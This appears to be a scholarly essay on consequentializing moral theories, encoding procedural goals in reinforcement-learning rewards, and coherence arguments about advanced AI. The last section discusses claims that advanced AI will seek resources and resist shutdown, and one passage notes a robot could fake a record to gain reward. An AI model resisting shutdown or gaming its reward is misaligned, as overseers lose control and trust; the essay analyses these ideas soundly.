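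- **Agent neutrality:** which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

The central step of the proof derives a ranking from choices between pairs. An option y ranks at least as high as x if y is right when the two are the only options. Suppose this ranking is not transitive, so that z ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as x, but z ranks below x. When all three are available, dominance makes z wrong, because z is wrong when x is the only alternative. If y were right, dominance would also make z wrong in a choice between y and z. But z is right in that choice, so y must be wrong. The same reasoning applied to x and y shows that x is wrong. No option is then right, which violates the second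 condition.

Ordinary morality seems to violate all three. Abe should prevent his own broken promise before other people's, and they should prevent theirs before his, which violates agent neutrality. An absolute ban on breaking promises creates a dilemma for someone who has made two promises that she cannot both keep. Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance says that an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, an act must produce at least 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the option that produces 80 becomes right even though the one that produces 100 is still available. The worker's rule about shifts also violates dominance, because she chooses 10 hours over 12 from one menu and 12 over 10 from another.

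Dreier, a consequentializer, replies by dismissing theories that allow dilemmas as implausible. Others would represent a dilemma with a cyclic ranking, in which every option ranks below another, but that means giving up transitivity.

Giving each agent a separate ranking is the obvious way to accommodate Abe, but Brown objects that there would then be no single good for everyone to maximise. He also points out that a combined ranking would contain comparisons between Abe's outcomes and Bert's that never affect what anyone should do, so many such rankings would fit equally well. These are reasonable objections to calling the theory consequentialist, but they hardly affect decision theory, which does not require Abe and Bert to share a ranking. Making the ranking relative to the menu would accommodate failures of dominance, but it would have the same drawback as the menu tags in the canteen.

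### Relevant properties and their weights

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) replace the single ranking of options with a specification of which properties matter in each context K and a weighing relation that ranks sets of properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, then x is right if and only if N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K) for every available option y.

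A context includes the menu and may also include the chooser, the time and other circumstances. Some properties of a meal, such as being vegetarian, stay the same on any menu, while others, such as being the highest-calorie option, depend on the context.

Their method handles the worker easily. The relevant properties are the length of a shift and whether it is the lightest on offer. Any shift that is not the lightest ranks above one that is, and otherwise the shorter shift ranks higher. This one relation selects 10, 12 and 14 hours from her three menus. For Abe, the relevant properties could be the number of broken promises and whether the chooser is now breaking one. Any option in which the chooser is not now breaking a promise ranks above any option in which he is. The same relation then applies to Abe and Bert, today and next week, because "the chooser" and "now" refer to whoever is choosing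 and when, so the weights no longer have to change.

Dietrich and List would classify both theories as non-consequentialist, because whether an option has the important property depends on the context. On their account, a consequentialist theory counts only properties that an option has in every context. They accept that we could make any theory consequentialist by redescribing the options to include the context, but consider the result uninformative.

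Dietrich and List's treatment of cyclic choices shows how properties can do more than reproduce verdicts. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. They give these options total welfare values of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Many people would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, because more welfare is better. But they would choose the first over the third, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment.

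To represent this, Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which the third option has only when the first is available. Any option without this property outweighs any option with it. A transitive weighing relation then gives all three verdicts. It also implies what to do when all three options are available, which the verdicts left open. The third is then disrespectful, and the second produces more welfare than the first, so we should save the 10,000. Someone who disagrees has a reason to reject the proposed explanation.

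This advantage depends on limiting which properties count. Dietrich and List prove that if "being option x in context K" is allowed as a property, a weighing relation can represent any verdicts. They conclude that we must first decide which properties could matter morally, so their method needs something like Broome's justifiers or Pettit's desired properties.

### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons

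The main objection to consequentializing is that two theories can prescribe the same actions but give different reasons for them. Portmore himself wrote in 2011 that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right". If Abe keeps his promise because he gave his friend his word, a theory that explains his action by his ranking of the outcomes seems to give the wrong reason. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued early in the twentieth century that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so its badness cannot explain its wrongness.

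Christopher Howard illustrates the problem with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill the sixth surely has to do with that person's value, but Howard argues that consequentializers must appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean.

Consequentializers can reply that the reason is part of the ranking. They can describe the outcome as one in which you use this person as a mere means to save others, and rank it low because of what you owe him. On Portmore's account, your duty to respect the victim gives you a duty to prefer not killing him, and that preference explains why killing him is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Howard's argument fallacious, because a reason that originates in the victim could still depend on what you ought to prefer.

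This shows that a ranking could be part of the explanation, but we need some independent way of knowing what the ranking is. In the encyclopedia's example, someone morally ought to turn her daughter in to the police, although it seems that she ought to prefer not to. Portmore's method treats this as a conflict and requires him to revise one of the two judgements. If we had built the ranking from the verdict that she ought to turn her daughter in, doing so would automatically rank higher. No conflict could arise, and the ranking could not explain the verdict. Dreier would probably not mind, since he doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome that is independent of what we should choose.

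Abe's special responsibility for what he does is an independent rationale that explains why his own promises should weigh more with him than Bert's. It doesn't explain why today's promises should count for more than next week's, because he is equally responsible for both. The weight of 100 was chosen only to produce the right verdict. Philosophers have proposed explanations of why it can be wrong to break a rule once to avoid breaking it more often later, but the question remains open.

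Listing the relevant properties does not establish what a person's reasons are either. Dietrich and List represent egoism in two ways. In one version, Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's matters when Bob is choosing. In the other, the chooser's own welfare always matters. Both versions give the same verdicts, but they might guide Ann differently if she forgot who she was.

### Telling a rule from a preference

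We could find out more about the worker by asking how she would feel if her manager assigned her the 8-hour shift. She will be disappointed if she likes long hours, but probably relieved if she works them out of duty, like Sen's garden-party guest when the host insists that the guest take the comfortable chair. Relief would rule out a simple taste for work. She could still have a preference about comprehensive outcomes, in which taking the lightest shift herself is worse than being given it.

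Abe's earlier decisions may reveal more. If his overriding aim is to break as few promises as possible, he has a reason to make very few. A rule against breaking promises does not give him this reason, although it may require him to take reasonable care to keep those he makes. So if he refuses to promise anything, he is probably trying to bring about an outcome, not just ruling out certain acts. A more carefully designed ranking could again hide the difference by giving weight only to a promise he is breaking now.

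A person's deliberation can provide evidence that her final choice does not. Someone who has already ruled out an option doesn't need to know what it offers. If Abe asks how many other promises he could save before he decides, he is presumably weighing them against his own. If he doesn't ask, he may be following a rule, or he may give his own promise so much weight that no number could change his mind. We could distinguish these possibilities by giving him a choice between acts with slightly different risks of breaking his promise. If he gives it overriding weight, he should let any number of other people's promises be broken to reduce that risk even slightly. A rule that only forbids knowingly breaking a promise wouldn't require this.

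Sen's notion of commitment makes the contrast less sharp. According to *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), someone who deliberates from commitment forms a new goal, perhaps for only one occasion, that gives priority to another person's good. On that reading, the dutiful worker who stays late is acting on a goal, but the goal need not belong to any stable ranking. Observing her on other evenings would help show whether it does, since a lasting preference should affect similar choices and a goal formed for one evening might not.

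Dilemmas may also bring out the difference. If Abe has made two promises and can keep only one, he can use a ranking to decide which to break and regard his choice as right. An absolute rule forbids both options. He may break the same promise under that rule, but he will think he has done wrong, not merely that he has been unlucky. An apology alone would not show which view he holds, because people also apologise for promises they think they were right to break.

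## Writing a procedure into a reward function

Someone watching the dutiful worker has to guess whether the worker is following a rule or a ranking. The designer of an artificial agent, by contrast, already knows which procedure she wants and has to find rewards that make it worth following. Whether she can find them depends largely on how much of the past can affect the rewards.

### States, policies and returns

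In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

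A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it never chooses at random. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.5, for example, rewards of 2, 0 and 4 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

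A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, or in some versions also on the next state. A history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines the reward function as history-based and treats Markov rewards as a special case. Most designers use Markov rewards because the usual algorithms need them. These algorithms calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, which works only if how the agent reached the state does not matter.

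The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If it holds for Markov rewards, a designer can express any procedural concern without referring to the past.

### Two treats a day

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea by separating the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. A reward function expresses the task if the resulting values or returns agree with the designer's set or ranking.

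Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. We can turn it into a story about a robot that hands out one treat every morning and one every evening, each time to Anna or to Ben. The state is just the time of day. The designer wants each child to get one treat a day and doesn't mind who goes first. A Markov reward assigns four numbers, m(Anna) and m(Ben) for the morning treat and e(Anna) and e(Ben) for the evening treat.

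| Policy | Acceptable? | Return from one day |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, then Ben | yes | m(Anna) + γe(Ben) |
| Ben, then Anna | yes | m(Ben) + γe(Anna) |
| Anna both times | no | m(Anna) + γe(Anna) |
| Ben both times | no | m(Ben) + γe(Ben) |

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two, because both sums contain the same four terms. For both acceptable policies to be better than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would have to be larger, which no choice of the four numbers or the discount factor can achieve. Bradley and Stefánsson's kidney example had the same structure, since the two coin tosses and the two outright gifts contained the same four parts.

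Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. In a shorter account of the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

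Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The proportion they could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient linear programming method that finds a suitable reward function for a given environment or shows that none exists. However, Markov rewards can express some tasks in each of two environments separately, even though no single reward function works in both.

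### When a Markov reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They start with preferences over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), some utility function over histories represents them. A history-based reward for each step can then be defined as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

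A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. Stated in terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. What has just happened may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it altogether, but it may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, whose expected sum represents them.

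The treat robot's designer has preferences that violate the fifth axiom. Let A be "Ben gets the evening treat" and B be "Anna gets the evening treat". The designer prefers A if Anna had the morning treat and B if Ben had it. But the axiom requires the difference in utility between A and B to be a non-negative multiple of u(A) − u(B) whoever had the morning treat, so her preference cannot reverse.

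Her preferences can satisfy the first four axioms. The fifth is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality, because it would also forbid the mother who has tossed a coin from caring who won. It is better understood as requiring the description of each step to include everything in the past that still matters. Savage's theory has a similar requirement for outcomes.

Abel and colleagues gave another type of counterexample, in which the designer distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it before stating their axioms, by assuming that the designer ranks policies only by the histories they produce. This assumption seems reasonable for most procedural concerns, though it would exclude a designer who cares what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

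### Adding the past to the state

The designer can repair the reward for the treat robot by splitting "evening" into two states.

| State | Reward for giving to Anna | Reward for giving to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0 | 0 |
| Evening, after Anna had the morning treat | 0 | 1 |
| Evening, after Ben had the morning treat | 1 | 0 |

The reward again depends only on the current state and action, and the robot earns the most by giving each child one treat a day. This is state augmentation, which is redescription applied to states. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the original counterexample.

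The method is older than the recent theorems. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The designer writes such conditions in a logic for describing the past, with operators for "previously", "at some time in the past", "always in the past" and "since". She can reward only the first delivery after a request, or give a larger reward for a faster one. For example, if separate rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ apply to deliveries within one, two and three steps, a robot that delivers in one step collects all three, while one that takes three steps collects only r₃.

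Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm then identifies which facts about the past affect the reward and attaches them to each state as a label. The expanded process must have the same actions and probabilities as the original, and every possible trajectory must receive the same rewards in both. The designer can use standard methods to find an optimal policy.

A reward machine does the same job with a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. The automaton moves between a few internal states when certain events occur, and it gives a reward on each move. In a standard test environment called Office World, an agent must complete three errands in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for them. The machine has to track only how many errands are done, so four internal states are enough. If the agent observes both its surroundings and the machine's state, the reward is Markov.

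*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. In its example of a mining task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, so the machine must record which metal the agent has collected. An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each transition and cannot represent noisy rewards, but the paper's stochastic machines can.

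Augmentation may require the designer to make comparisons she would not otherwise face. At any moment the agent chooses between ways of continuing a single history, but a reward function also compares different histories. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) separates these two kinds of preference. It starts with a ranking across histories and derives the preferences that apply after each one, because the reverse derivation would need additional assumptions. Dreier's questions to Maurice about holidays that nobody could offer him asked for comparisons across histories.

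### Taking turns over ten rounds

A designer rarely needs to record the whole past. Suppose that a robot gives away one item in each of ten rounds, to Anna, Ben or Carl, and that the designer wants their shares to be as equal as possible. The most equal divisions give one person four items and the other two three each. If the state records only the round number, no Markov reward can rank all of these divisions above all the others. For example, suppose that rounds 3 to 10 give Anna two items, Ben two and Carl four. The first two rounds then raise the same problem as the two treats: Anna and Ben should get one item each, in either order.

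The designer could instead reward one fixed schedule, such as giving items to Anna, Ben and Carl in rotation, with the tenth going to Anna. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic stationary policy optimal. But the schedule doesn't correct for mistakes. If Anna accidentally gets Ben's item in the second round and the schedule then continues, she will end up with five items and Ben with two. The tenth item should go to Ben, but giving it to Anna still earns more reward.

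A reward function can reward equal shares directly only if the state includes something about earlier rounds. Ten rounds have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, but only (12 × 11)/2 = 66 possible combinations of final item counts. Across all stages of the process, the robot would need 88,573 states to remember every history, but only 286 to remember the item counts.

The designer can now give a reward of 1 after the tenth round if the shares are four, three and three, in any order. About 21% of the histories (12,600) end with this split, but only three of the 66 possible final counts have it. The counts are an adequate summary because they determine the reward and the robot can update them using only the old counts and the latest recipient.

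A regular rotation produces the same final counts as giving Anna the first four items, Ben the next three and Carl the last three, so rewarding equal shares does not ensure that people take turns. If the designer wants everyone to have one item before anyone has another, a reward machine only needs to track who has already had one in the current cycle. This takes seven states (nobody, one of the three people, or two of them), plus an eighth for a broken rotation. These eight states are enough for any number of rounds.

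The designer's choice of what to record therefore limits what she can reward. If the label contains the full history, she can reward any pattern of giving, much as the menu tags in the canteen allowed any pattern of choice. If it contains only the running counts, she can still reward taking turns, for example by giving a reward whenever an item goes to someone who has had the fewest so far. But she cannot reward the robot for repeating whichever order it chose in the first cycle, because the counts after three rounds are the same whatever that order was. A reward for the final counts alone does not depend on order. A smaller label also leaves the robot with fewer situations to learn about.

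### Why a private coin toss adds nothing

However much of the past the state includes, the value of a policy is still an average over trajectories:

V(π) = Σ P(τ given π) × G(τ),

where τ stands for a trajectory. Suppose that the robot privately tosses a coin at the start, follows policy π₁ with probability p, and otherwise follows π₂. Each trajectory's probability is then the weighted average of its probabilities under the two policies, so

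V(mixture) = pV(π₁) + (1 − p)V(π₂).

This can never exceed both V(π₁) and V(π₂). That holds whether the reward is Markov or history-based, because each trajectory's return stays the same.

As with the mother's coin, a designer who thinks it fairer to toss a coin for a single treat therefore cannot express this by rewarding only the final allocation. She can express it if the robot triggers the toss as an event in the environment and the result enters the state. She could then give a higher reward when the treat goes to the child who won the recorded toss than when it is given without a toss. As before, the record would have to include the odds. It would also have to be reliable, because otherwise the robot could earn the extra reward by creating the record without holding a fair toss.

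Some unfairness that looks similar is easier to deal with. Suppose the robot with two treats a day tosses a private coin once and then gives every treat to the winner forever. Before the toss, both children have the same expected number of treats in the mornings and in the evenings. Under a Markov reward where the state records only the time of day, a policy's value depends only on these expected numbers, so this policy is worth exactly as much as a private toss between "Anna, then Ben" and "Ben, then Anna". But a single day's record shows that one child got both treats. The augmented reward is zero on such a day, so it distinguishes the two policies.

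Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, offers a different solution to the two-treat problem, which uses several reward functions and sets a minimum for each. If Ben's treats count 1 each and γ = 0.9, the four deterministic policies give him discounted totals of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10. The designer can require the expected total to be at least 2 and at most 8, and only the two acceptable policies pass. Miura proves that such thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often, on average, as an unacceptable one. But the robot that tosses a coin once and favours the winner for ever gives Ben an expected total of 5, so it passes too. The thresholds therefore work only if the designer can rule out random policies.

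### A limit on expected cost

Designers often want an agent to do well at one thing while keeping something else within limits. A constrained Markov decision process represents this with one reward to maximise and limits on the expected totals of other rewards or costs. In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5.

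If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected reward and its expected cost are both p. The best permitted policy therefore has p = 0.5. Suppose we try to replace the limit with a single reward function, r. The value of the policy is

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B).

If r(A) and r(B) differ, the only optimal policy is to always choose the action with the higher reward. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, including the one that always breaks the limit. No single reward function makes the half-and-half policy the only optimum, and there is no earlier history to add to the state.

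Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of cost doesn't give the agent a reason to choose the right mixture. At the right penalty, 1 per unit, A is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as B, so the agent is indifferent between them. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this problem and simulates almost the same example. The policy swings back and forth between the two extremes when the penalty adjusts more slowly than the policy, but settles at one half when the penalty adjusts faster. The agent can therefore learn the right behaviour from a penalty that keeps changing, but not from a fixed reward.

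The case violates two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with a slightly larger example. B is better than A because A exceeds the limit. By independence, B should then be at least as good as an even mixture of A and B, but the mixture is better because it is permitted and has a higher reward. Continuity also fails. The even mixture is better than B, and B is better than A, so some combination of the even mixture and A should be exactly as good as B. But adding any chance of A to the even mixture breaks the limit, which makes the result worse than B.

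With a limit on expected cost, the right choice also depends on what might have happened. Szepesvári describes an agent that may start on the left or on the right. On the left, it can stay and earn 0 on both a main reward and a second reward, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Starting on the right earns 1 on both. The agent should maximise the main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above, and future rewards don't count. An agent that starts on the left may move right with probability 1/3 if the chance of starting on the right was 25%, and with probability 2/3 if that chance was 40%. Its situation on the left is the same in both cases, so, like Machina's agent, it has to take account of a branch that didn't happen.

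A limit on actual cost is much easier to express. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B ten times and its total cost must never exceed five. The designer can add the number of A's so far to the state and impose a large penalty for the sixth. Augmenting the state is enough here because the rule applies to each trajectory. A designer should therefore ask whether she cares about the average over possible trajectories or about each one before giving up on a single reward function. Someone who would be harmed by high costs on a particular day probably cares about each one.

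### Several objectives, risk and unused options

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks and find that Markov rewards can express very few of the tasks in them. They use a strict standard, under which the reward function must rank all policies as the designer does, not just pick the same best policy. They chose it because an agent in a complex environment will probably never find the best policy, so the reward also has to guide it correctly among the imperfect ones.

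A single Markov reward can express a task with several objectives only if the designer ranks policies by a weighted sum of their values on those objectives. Except in trivial cases, this rules out maximising the lowest of those values, giving one objective absolute priority, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another.

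Suppose the objectives are Anna's and Ben's expected shares of a single treat. A designer who wants to maximize the smaller share prefers a coin toss, which gives each child 1/2, to giving either child the treat outright, which leaves the other with 0. Under a weighted sum, the toss can never score higher than both of these options. Skalse and Abate compare their result with Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond used his coin-toss example against Harsanyi's theory.

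A designer may prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually represent this caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root or a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled version of the other. A designer therefore can't build the concave function into a new Markov reward over the same states.

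Recording the running total removes this obstacle. A step that raises the total from 4 to 9 can then receive a reward of √9 − √4 = 1, and without discounting, the rewards for a whole trajectory add up to the square root of its total. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention recent work that uses a similar record for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Recording the total does not help with every attitude to risk, because some depend on the whole distribution of totals. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal chance and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The best policy is to take the opposite of the first result, which always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1 −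 3 × 0 = 1.

Augmentation, which Bowling and colleagues say solves this problem, does let a designer reward taking the opposite, but no augmentation can reproduce her scores for all policies. If one policy always gave a total of 1 and another always gave 3, choosing between them by a private coin toss would give an average of 2 and a variance of 1. The mixture would score −1, which is worse than either policy, whereas the expected return of a mixture always lies between the expected returns of its parts.

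The third family is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. For any single environment, an ordinary reward function can express a modal task. But if the modal element makes a real difference, no ordinary reward function expresses the task in all environments, because the same state may allow a return in one and not in another.

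Many of Sen's examples have this form, including his contrast between fasting and starving. The designer can add the available options to the state, as Sen's notation adds the menu, but someone has to work out what they are. Skalse and Abate object that marking every state from which a return is possible takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the point of reinforcement learning is to manage without it. This objection is strong against listing the states by hand, but weaker if the agent learns a model of its environment and calculates its options from that, and Skalse and Abate themselves outline an algorithm for a wide class of modal tasks.

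### Beyond a single number

Some recent work replaces the single reward with a more expressive description of the goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer who thinks no benefit could justify any added chance of a particular unsafe outcome. It shows that such preferences require a reward with two components. The agent first compares policies by the probability of staying safe, and considers ordinary reward only to break a tie. A policy with a 0.1% chance of disaster and a reward of 1 therefore beats one with a 0.2% chance and a reward of a million.

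These preferences violate continuity but satisfy independence, so the agent always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary if future rewards are discounted. An agent with a limit on expected cost may have to choose at random. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon. Absolute moral prohibitions face a similar difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events do not affect the ranking of future ones, so a second reward component cannot replace a record of the past.

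Abel and Ho compare about a dozen such ways to specify goals. They treat a reward function as a sentence in a language, whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. In their table, cost limits, strict priorities, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic can all express more than Markov rewards can. Tracking the full probability distribution of the return doesn't expand what can be expressed if the agent still ranks policies by the average, although it may help the agent learn. They also compare how easy it is to compute with each language. Temporal logic, which reward machines often represent, still works with the standard algorithms and is one of only two languages in the table that they credit with expressing goals about time.

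## Whether maximising a utility over histories says anything about an AI system

An observer of a finished AI system has the opposite task to its designer, since she must infer what the system is maximising from what it does. If the utility function can depend on the whole history, including the system's own actions, she can always find one that fits. Whether she learns anything about the system from it is a central question in the debate about how advanced AI will behave.

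### A reward that fits any policy

For any deterministic policy π, which may depend on the whole history h, we can define a reward that is 1 if the action taken after h is the one π would take and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No agent can collect more, so π is optimal whatever it does. As with the tagged menus and lotteries, the reward function only redescribes the behaviour.

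The proof assumes that the process never ends. Suppose a robot's policy is to work for two hours, switch itself off in the third, and carry on working if it is still running after that. Switching off earns 1 and then nothing. Staying on earns 0 for the third hour and 1 for every later hour, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The robot therefore earns more by breaking its policy. We can repair the construction by giving 0 for each action that fits the policy and −1 for each that does not. The policy then earns 0, and any departure from it earns less.

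If the policy depends only on the current state, an ordinary Markov reward is enough, with R(s, a) = 1 when a is the policy's action in state s. The trick therefore works because the act itself counts as part of the outcome, and the reward needs a record of the past only when the policy uses one.

Rewards that depend on the state alone are more restrictive. Suppose a robot starts in a kitchen and each minute either stays where it is or moves between the kitchen and the hall. With γ = 0.5, the returns are as follows.

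| Behaviour | 1 for being in the kitchen | 1 for being in the hall | 1 for being in either | 1 for each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Moves to the hall and stays | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paces back and forth | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |

If a robot is rewarded only for which room it is in, pacing between two rooms can never be the single best policy. If one room has a higher reward, the robot should settle there, and if both have the same reward, all policies tie. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call such a pattern of visits dominated. A reward for moving, by contrast, makes pacing the only optimal policy. But if we allow ties, even rewards for rooms don't rule out any policy, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

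### From coherence to goals

According to an influential argument, we can predict something about advanced AI from the axioms of rational choice. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, set it out roughly like this.

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. (Here that means a strategy that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in none.)
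2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. We will therefore be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

People who make the argument usually add that such systems will probably be goal-directed, acquire resources and resist shutdown. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

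The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that the last step does not follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates the point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches constantly. We can represent it as maximising utility, and nobody can trick it out of anything it values, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

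Shah did not conclude that advanced AI will lack goals. People may well build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, but the axioms provide no evidence for that prediction.

In a world that an AI system could predict perfectly, its choices would not involve lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. A powerful system with a harmful goal would be just as dangerous in that world as in ours, because the danger comes from which outcomes the system ranks highest, and the axioms don't determine which those are.

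### What money pumps establish

Thornley disputes the first step instead. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions, and none of them is about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference between them, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

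A dealer might try to exploit the gap. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar, and the dealer gets her to swap them for the album, then the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley points out that she can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes strictly less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album rather than swap it for the egg alone. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming, this rule never requires her to act against a preference.

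The rule depends on the agent's past, as the choices of Machina's agent did. Someone who has always owned the album may swap it for the plain egg, but someone who gave up the egg and a dollar for it may not, even though both now face the same two options. So a procedural concern protects an agent with incomplete preferences from the money pump.

Thornley concludes that no utility function can represent such an agent, whereas Shah holds that some utility function fits any behaviour. The claims are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Thornley's outcomes are eggs, albums and dollars, and no utility function over those can represent the gaps in the woman's preferences. A utility function that rewards each action that fits her rule reproduces everything she does, but it replaces those gaps with preferences she does not have.

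Adam Bales examined the same argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* Harris's short account of the paper, *Summary*, lists three claims that would let us predict how AI systems behave: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do.

Bales finds a gap in the second claim because no money pump guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. An agent might put avoiding a disaster strictly before everything else, like the agents with two-part rewards that Shakerinava and colleagues studied. It will pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. This may be a poor bargain, but the agent gets some safety for its penny. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley notes that the arguments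 for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness.

Shah's point casts doubt on the third claim, because if the utility function can be anything, we can't predict anything about a system from the fact that it maximises one. Bales suggests that it may sometimes be more useful to ask what goals, if any, an AI system is likely to develop than to look for a formal model of how it decides.

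### The best defence of the argument

Defenders of the coherence argument can accept all this and still claim, as Grace does against Shah, that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it. Suppose a delivery system already has preferences about where parcels end up, but they are inconsistent. It prefers depot A to B, B to C and C to A, and so drives the same parcel round in circles. If the system or its developers detect the waste and fix it, the system will reliably deliver parcels somewhere, and so will have become more goal-directed by becoming more coherent.

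This works only because the system cared about where parcels end up. The twitching robot has nothing to repair, and a driver who loves circular routes wastes nothing by their own standards.

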